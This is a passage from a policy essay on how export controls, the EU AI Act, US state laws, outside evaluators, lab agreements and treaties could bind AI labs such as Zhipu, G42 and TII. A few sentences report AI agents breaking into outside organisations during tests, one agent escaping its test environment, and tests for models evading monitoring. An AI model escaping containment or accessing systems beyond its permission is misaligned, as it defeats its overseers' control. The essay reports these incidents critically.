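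The parent test applies wherever the buyer operates, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) explains, so a Beijing company can't avoid it by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The Bureau also tried to extend the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but in November 2025 it suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

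### From the diffusion rule to controls on remote access

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for access to AI chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security measures.

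The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is the closest that general US export rules have come to a capability threshold. But its threshold was based on training compute, not on what a model could do, and it exempted published weights, so it would not have restricted a Chinese lab that released its models openly.

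The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. That rule had moved the parent test, which dated from 2023, to a different part of the regulations. Exporters therefore asked whether the test had lapsed too (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) answered on 31 May 2026 that the test still applied because it predated the diffusion rule.

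In January 2026 the government loosened the limits on chips for China. The Bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips like the H200. Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began to consider them case by case, provided that their performance score is below 21,000 and their memory is not too fast. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

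- Sales to China must not delay American customers' orders.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave.

The laboratory only confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. Nobody has to test the models that a Chinese lab trains on them. The supply conditions mainly protect American buyers and the American lead in AI.

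The change lets a company in Shanghai ask for case-by-case treatment if the chips are going to China, but the Bureau still presumes refusal if they are going to the company's data centre in another country. Zhipu gains nothing in either case, because exporters must certify that a sale doesn't break the rules on prohibited recipients.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres elsewhere. The Bureau restricted this on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. The limit is a combined score of 12 million at one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

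That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed for 16-bit calculations, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations named in the diffusion rule. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train a frontier model at one site. A company could still rent from several unlinked data centres, and running a finished model takes much less computing.

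The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-based companies. It also formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the aim was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

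Enforcement of US export controls has been slower than rulemaking. The US government put seven Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). American lawmakers asked why it had taken so long.

### What the Entity List did to Zhipu

When the Commerce Department listed Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries in January 2025, it wrote in the Federal Register that their advanced AI research was helping to modernise China's military. It did not describe a particular weapon or project. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business, because it had mastered the core technology for building large models.

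So far Zhipu's prediction has held up fairly well. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image model it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Five months later it released GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated so highly. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu down. A shortage of good chips might explain why GLM-5.3 scored well below the best American models at hacking, but nobody can observe how Zhipu would have done without the listing.

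The listing also gives Zhipu no reason to adopt a red line. The US government objected to who benefits from Zhipu's research, not to what its models can do, so even an excellent safety framework would not get the company off the list. Removal requires the unanimous agreement of a committee of US departments. A company that has already lost access to American chips also has little left to lose by ignoring American concerns about safety.

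Chip controls are weaker still against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to the technology news site TNW's September 2026 report *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US security agencies issued an advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory does not restrict anyone's purchases, so it would add little to the limits on Zhipu even if Zhipu were one of the other three companies.

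An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters, November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). If the official is right, the United States could deny a lab every chip on the control list and still help improve its models by selling it answers from American ones. A distilled model may also gain the original model's skill at biology or hacking without all of its refusals.

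### What the UAE received in July 2026

The US government treated the UAE differently. In November 2025 it licensed the sale to G42 of chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, with what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The State Department made further access depend on "demonstrable security compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Then, on 10 July 2026, the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for the UAE government and certain companies.

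*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in the Federal Register, sets out the terms on which the Bureau moved the UAE into Group A:5 from two restricted groups, one for chemical and biological items and one for missile technology. The move did not give every Emirati buyer the same freedom as Japanese or German buyers.

UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, can receive AI chips indefinitely without a licence. They can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exemption to receive many military items, some satellites and equipment restricted for "crime control" reasons. The United States imposes crime-control restrictions partly to keep police equipment away from forces that abuse human rights. The ministries most likely to use AI for weapons and surveillance therefore received the broadest permission.

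Eight American companies and their subsidiaries received the same permissions in the UAE: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list, though any company may apply. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 received permission for AI chips only, and that permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. The two companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again.

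Suppose an American dealer wants to ship a container of Nvidia AI servers to each recipient in the table, for use in China in Zhipu's case and in the UAE for the rest.

| Recipient | Does the dealer need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UAE interior ministry | No | The approval covers government agencies |
| G42 in March 2027 | No | The temporary approval is still in force |
| G42 in May 2027, still Emirati | Yes, unless the Bureau has approved it again | The temporary approval has expired |
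| MGX | Yes | The Bureau "intends to favorably review" applications |
| TII | Probably, unless the Bureau treats it as a government agency | The approval excludes state-owned corporations and grantees |
| Zhipu | Yes, and the Bureau would very probably refuse | Zhipu is on the Entity List |

TII is the hardest case. It is the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, which is a reason to treat it as part of an agency. But the council also funds it, and the approval does not cover organisations that receive government grants. Selling to the council instead would not help the dealer, because every organisation that will use the servers needs approval. TII could ask the Bureau for a decision, which the commerce secretary must make within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

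US officials would judge TII by American national security and foreign policy interests, including how well it complies with export rules. The rule does not require applicants to submit a safety framework or any test results for their models. TII promised in Seoul to publish a framework and has not done so, but this would not count against it unless officials chose to raise it.

### Was the rule a reward or a security measure?

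The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives mainly military and diplomatic reasons for the change. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. It adds that the UAE is committed to preventing misuse of American technology and has promised to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States.

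Critics doubted that the United States had received enough in return. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that the UAE made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The old licences came with conditions, but only a first batch of chips had reached G42 before the US government dropped the licence requirement. Officials can no longer make the next licence conditional on better protection for model weights or limits on who uses the chips remotely.

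The November rule has since addressed part of this criticism. The Bureau wrote in July that its approval of Emirati buyers did not override restrictions on particular uses and users. The new limit on remote access is such a restriction, so G42's suppliers should need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese companies more computing than the limit allows. But the rule does not replace the broader security conditions in the old licences.

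TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 had agreed by February 2026 to build a monitoring system for American officials. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that the system would let them check whether anyone was using G42's computing clusters in breach of export rules. If it works, it could catch a Chinese company renting more capacity than the rules permit, but it is not designed to detect G42 training a model that crosses the company's own cyber threshold.

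Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the critical commentary inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new export status would improve security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a point, because American companies with well-protected data centres can now expand in the UAE more easily. But his company benefits from the rule, and better protection against theft does not limit what the legitimate owner may do.

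Senator Elizabeth Warren had a different objection and called for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify about the rule and its risks to national security, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports. MGX, which the Bureau promised to treat favourably, had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

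Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, which predates the July rule, describes another connection. Four days before Trump's inauguration, Emirati investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42, spent half a billion dollars on almost half of World Liberty Financial. The report counts at least ten later administration decisions that benefited the UAE. Helberg told Congress that the suspicion made no sense because the United States wants to export AI chips anyway.

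The payments weaken the idea that a foreign government is a more neutral judge than a home government. Abu Dhabi may be too close to G42 to limit it, but the US president's family has also done business with G42's chairman. The US government also wants Emirati investment and military help, and it could lose both by being strict. The payments don't prove that anyone bought a policy, and TNW notes that no authority has found misconduct.

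### G42's search for American owners

G42's permission to buy chips will expire long before it can finish its largest project, a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that the company will become mostly American-owned, according to Just Security. In July, when the Wall Street Journal reported that shares might be sold to Americans, the new rule gave G42 at least nine months of unrestricted chip purchases, according to Al Bayan.

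In September, news outlets reported larger plans. Cailian Press (2026), a Chinese financial news service, wrote on 3 September that G42 had held exploratory talks with possible investors about raising billions of dollars. A day later, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary of the Bloomberg article, the options included bringing in an American majority shareholder and setting up a new company in the United States. G42 said it did not comment on confidential discussions. No agreement was publicly known by early December.

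The rule does not define "US company." Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* interprets the phrase to mean a company headquartered in the United States. The promise Emirati officials reportedly made was about who owns the shares. The difference matters for red lines because only the headquarters counts under the Seoul commitments.

The table applies the Seoul definition and the parent test to several possible deals. The Bureau uses the parent test for companies linked to China and other D:5 countries, not for G42, but the same reasoning could help it decide whether G42 had become American.

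| What G42 does | Home government under the Seoul commitments | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a minority stake to Americans and stays in Abu Dhabi | UAE | UAE |
| Sells a majority to one American company and stays in Abu Dhabi | UAE | United States |
| Sells a majority to many American investors, none of whom controls it, and stays in Abu Dhabi | UAE | Probably UAE, since no company stands above G42 |
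| Moves its head office to the United States but remains a subsidiary of an Emirati company | United States | UAE |
| Moves its head office and sells a majority to one American company | United States | United States |

Under the Seoul text, G42's home government therefore depends on where the company is headquartered, regardless of who owns it. In the fourth case, G42 could ask American officials for input on its thresholds while an Emirati parent still chose its directors. That would satisfy the wording of the commitments without giving the lab an independent adviser.

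An American parent could make a real difference in the second case by replacing the board, publishing test results and refusing to release a model. But G42's staff and data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Emirati officials could order the staff to hand over a model, and the government would still be a major customer. China's action against Manus shows that a state may claim authority over a company even after the company has moved its head office.

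If G42 did move to the United States, its new home government would be the one that designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing a military customer's terms. An American-owned G42 would have more legal protection than an Emirati one in refusing a military customer, because it could sue, as Anthropic did. It would also have to consider what two governments' militaries wanted, and both might want the same thing.

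### How export controls compare with CFIUS

Export controls and CFIUS both let the US government influence a lab it has no ordinary power to regulate, but at different points and by different means.

| | CFIUS | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them | A foreigner gains control of a US business, or certain rights in a sensitive one | Somebody exports, resells or transfers a controlled item, or changes its use |
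| What they reach | The US business and the terms of the investment | American technology worldwide, and many foreign chips made with it |
| Whose interests they serve | US national security | US national security and foreign policy |
| Whether anyone can contest a decision | Companies can answer unclassified evidence; courts can review the procedure but not the president's findings | Exporters can appeal within the Commerce Department and listed companies can ask for removal; courts have a very limited role |
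| Whether they examine model capabilities | Not as far as is known | The chip rules do not; an individual order can |

Export controls reach much further than CFIUS does. CFIUS could do nothing about a dangerous model that G42 trained with its own money in Abu Dhabi, but the Bureau could stop G42's next delivery of chips. It could not, however, disable the chips G42 already had or take back the model. The Bureau therefore has the most influence over a lab that is still expanding and needs more chips.

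People outside the government have weaker rights under export controls. The law exempts the Bureau from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a rule, and it bars most lawsuits over how the Bureau used its powers. The government issued both the January rule for China and the July rule for the UAE without prior public comment. The November rule also took effect immediately, though the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. None of these procedures gives a formal role to the people whom an Emirati or Chinese model might harm.

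The last row of the table has one important exception. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of what officials thought the models could do. Export controls can therefore be used to restrict a model because of its capabilities. But the order worked because an American company ran both models and could switch them off. The Department could not cut off access in this way to a model that Zhipu trains on Chinese chips and posts online.

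### Could the United States make safety a condition of buying chips?

The US government could demand more when G42's approval comes up for renewal. The Bureau could require outside testers to check G42's models against the company's biological and cyber thresholds, with the results going to both governments. If a model crossed a threshold and G42 released it without the promised safeguards, the company could lose its chips. The Bureau already makes exporters pay for independent tests of chips for China and has attached security conditions to G42's licences, so both demands have some precedent.

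G42's concessions so far suggest that it would accept a good deal to keep its supply of US chips. Zhipu, which the US government cut off, made no comparable concession and turned to Huawei. Evidence from two companies in such different countries isn't conclusive, but it suggests that access with conditions influences a lab's behaviour more than a complete ban does. A ban may still be better for slowing the lab down.

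The United States would be asking G42 for something it does not require of OpenAI or Google. The US framework for testing new models is secret and voluntary for developers. Emirati officials could reasonably object to an American civil servant enforcing a bioweapon threshold in Abu Dhabi but not in San Francisco. The demand would be easier to defend if it applied to every large buyer of advanced chips, including American ones, but American labs would strongly resist that.

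Conditions on chips would also protect people unevenly. As with CFIUS, the United States has less reason to act when the victims are abroad, particularly when it depends on the foreign government for military help, as it does with the UAE. This would be the case, for example, if Emirati police used G42's model against a local journalist. In July, the United States made equipment for such police forces easier to buy.

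Other governments could copy the method. TNW reports that China has been considering export controls on its own models and chips. If Beijing restricted the release of Zhipu's weights abroad, it might prevent many people from getting a dangerous model, which no American rule can do. It could also use that power to stop foreign testers from examining the models and to reserve the strongest ones for its own security services.

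## Who else could set or check the line?

Export controls give the United States power over labs abroad, but it uses those controls mainly for its own security. Five other candidates could set or check a lab's red lines: the markets where it sells its models, states within a federal country, independent evaluators, rival labs, and groups of national governments. Each needs to bind a lab abroad, cover the state's own use of AI, and withstand the home government's opposition. The European Union (EU) comes closest to meeting the first and third requirements. None of the five does much to limit how a state uses AI in its own armed forces or security services.

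### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a company simply for refusing a request for information.

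The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add models below that level. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For TII's Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.8 × 10^24. TII would not face the heaviest duties for a model of that size unless the Commission added it.

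The Act does not list red lines. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, which gives developers one approved way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's clause on thresholds, which METR quotes, a company that signs must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company can no longer leave out the line, but it still chooses where the line goes, as it does under the Seoul commitments.

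The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Zhipu, G42 and TII are not on the list. Any provider may sign, and refusing does not exempt a company from the EU AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Mistral had published no safety framework by METR's last count, so if its models pose systemic risk, European regulators may see red lines that the company has not made public.

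The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, so Zhipu may or may not have been among them. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel. An engineer at G42 might be able to use it, but European law could not protect that engineer from prosecution in Abu Dhabi.

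On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would work on a model that Anthropic runs on its own servers, but it would not remove copies of Zhipu's weights that Europeans had already downloaded.

The Act is also hard to apply to a model that a lab has not released. The AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and asked both labs about incidents in which their AI systems gained access to outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, also says that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, while OpenAI's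 agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The Act's exemption for purely military and national security AI would not cover a model that Larkfield, the invented Californian lab, sold to European hospitals as well as the Pentagon. A separate version built only for the Pentagon would be exempt. The Act gives the Commission no control over what Chinese police do with Zhipu's models in China.

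A home government can obstruct European law even though it cannot repeal it. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and Beijing could argue that the AI Office is such a body. The US order that suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that Washington could keep a model from European testers. Europe also has less leverage over a lab whose most important customer is its own state, because it would lose less by leaving the European market.

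### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes an American lab's promises about red lines enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that covers its capability thresholds, according to the text METR quotes. As in Europe, the company sets its own thresholds. But if it ignores its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company that can raise billions in a single round, so the law probably works more through publicity and lawsuits than through the fine.

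California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold may exclude some of the most capable models. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the legal total could be higher if Anthropic's figure left them out. If the figure included them, a model could be dangerous enough to cross Anthropic's own threshold and still fall outside the law.

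New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a similar design. It is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a developer to be headquartered in the United States, but few foreign labs are likely to meet the conditions. Zhipu's 2024 revenue was only about $43 million. G42 may earn enough, but nothing public shows that it has trained a large enough model.

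California's SB 53 deliberately avoids conflict with the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Pentagon bought Claude for any lawful use, California could not use SB 53 to prevent a lawful operation, however dangerous.

Congress can override both laws, and some members have tried. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

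AI companies may also want federal law to override state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft for a federal bill that would have replaced much state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. A single national standard would spare labs from following fifty different sets of rules, and it could be stricter than California's. But the federal government would both write the rules and buy the models, and no state could keep a stricter limit as a backup.

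### What independent evaluators can see

An independent evaluator can't stop a release, but it can tell the public that a lab has crossed its own line. How much it can reveal depends on the lab. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, an ability for which several companies have thresholds. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

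That is a legitimate reason, and METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible meanings. METR is better placed than an evaluator that depends on fees from labs, because it relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. But it needs developers' goodwill to get access, and a lab that disliked one assessment could decline the next.

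Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the work has begun and calls for legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a listed company must have a financial auditor, even though it chooses which one.

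Evaluators can test published weights without permission, so they can examine Zhipu's and TII's open models much as CAISI examined GLM-5.2. They cannot see models that either developer is still training. At G42, they would need an invitation from the company, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

Evaluators mostly cannot check how a state uses a model. They need a security clearance to inspect a classified military system, and even then they may not be able to publish what they find. The home government can also block an assessment by classifying the results or refusing to let foreign staff see the model. An evaluator in another country could still test downloaded weights and publish the results, which an authoritarian government would find much harder to suppress.

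### Could the labs agree on a limit themselves?

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

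OpenAI suggested perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

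Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A basic problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

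OpenAI's models illustrate this problem. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It might also have encouraged labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

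Kaplan would instead use a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors in the labs to verify the numbers. His objections are convincing against using loss as the only limit, but OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Neither company has proposed a capability level that both would treat as a red line.

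Checking such an agreement would be difficult but may be possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips perform and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown would cut this share from 66 to 20 per cent. They concede that labs could cheat a basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

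Labs have already delayed work to their own disadvantage. According to Constantin, OpenAI wrote that in September it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. These delays are better evidence of good faith than another pledge would be, but both companies decided for themselves when to resume.

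A limit agreed between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Zhipu, G42 or TII, and none of the three is known to have joined the discussion. One advantage of such a limit over the laws in Europe and California is that a ceiling on what a model can do also limits what an army or police force can do with it. But the home government could try to build its own model or order a lab to exceed the ceiling. It could also challenge the agreement under competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking that law.

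The US government has so far encouraged labs to supervise themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. A binding accord would solve the enforcement problem in the United States but put the home government back in charge.

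### What governments have agreed with one another

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States and the UAE, and a representative of the EU promised to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended the meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The Chinese company Zhipu had signed the companies' commitments the day before, and so agreed to set thresholds that its government did not promise to help define.

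The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit did not set any thresholds themselves. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) set out a plan to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, with no capability thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

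The Seoul statement also leaves out the hardest cases of state use. It commits governments to frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, which would exclude a model that an army keeps for itself. Its example of weapons risk is a model that helps "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. The ministers affirmed that states should act consistently with the weapons conventions and human rights law, but only in line with their existing obligations.

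According to Constantin, Altman took the idea of common standards for frontier AI to the UN Security Council in September 2026. A treaty could make such standards binding, but only on the states that joined it. The Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but the United States and China, where Anthropic and Zhipu are based, could each veto any limit they disliked, while the UAE has no veto.

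Direct talks between the two largest AI powers may achieve more than a general declaration. Amodei writes that the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and he wants further coordination on safety. A hotline could help if a model escaped its developer's control and spread across borders, but it would not establish when either country should stop training a model.

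The table applies the three tests to the four labs. "Override" includes a home government's power to prevent a limit from working in practice.

| Candidate | Zhipu | G42 | TII | Anthropic | Covers use by the state? | Can the home government override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bound if it offers models in the EU | Bound if it offers models in the EU | The same, probably with lighter duties | Bound; has signed the code | Not purely military or national security uses | Cannot repeal it, but can withhold data or models |
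| California and New York laws | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably not covered | Covered for models above the training limit | California excludes lawful federal activity | Congress can; China and the UAE can only obstruct |
| Independent evaluators | Can test published weights | Need an invitation to see unreleased models | Can test published weights | Work inside the company with its consent | Rarely | Yes, by denying access or classifying results |
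| Agreement among labs | No known part | No known part | No known part | Supports shared measures; no limit agreed | Indirectly, through a ceiling on capability | Yes |
| Agreement among states | China did not sign the Seoul statement | The UAE signed the Seoul statement, which is not binding | The same as G42 | The US signed the Seoul statement, which is not binding | Barely | Yes, by refusing to join or comply |

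### Do outsiders have a mandate?

Even if outsiders could limit another country's AI, they might not have the right to do so. Chinese and Emirati citizens do not elect the European Parliament, and nobody in Brussels has to answer to them if a strict rule delays a useful medical model. Outsiders also have their own interests. A European regulator may want to help European companies, and the United States wants to stay ahead of China. A government could reasonably suspect that a foreign safety limit was meant to hold back its own industry.

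The usual argument for giving other countries a say is that severe harms cross borders. If somebody used a model from Beijing to start an epidemic, it could kill people in Brazil who had no say in the model's release. International law has a related principle. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State. The comparison is imperfect, because smoke has a traceable source and an epidemic may not, but a government that claims sovereignty over a lab has a corresponding duty to keep it from harming other countries.

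The EU regulates what companies offer in Europe, so Zhipu can avoid most of its rules by staying out. That makes the AI Act easier to defend than an order about what a lab may train in Beijing, though a lab that wants European customers may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

States can also consent to outside checks. China, the UAE and the United States have all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. A similar agreement on AI would give inspectors a mandate from the home government, but governments would worry about exposing military and commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, partly because of such worries.

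Cross-border harm justifies outside limits on bioweapons, hacking and loss of control, but it is a much weaker reason to intervene when a government uses a domestic model to track a dissident. The case for intervening there rests on human rights. The United States has ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, China has signed but not ratified it, and the UAE has not joined it. Outsiders therefore have a weaker treaty basis for objecting to surveillance in China and the UAE than in the United States, even though citizens of those two countries have less power to object themselves.
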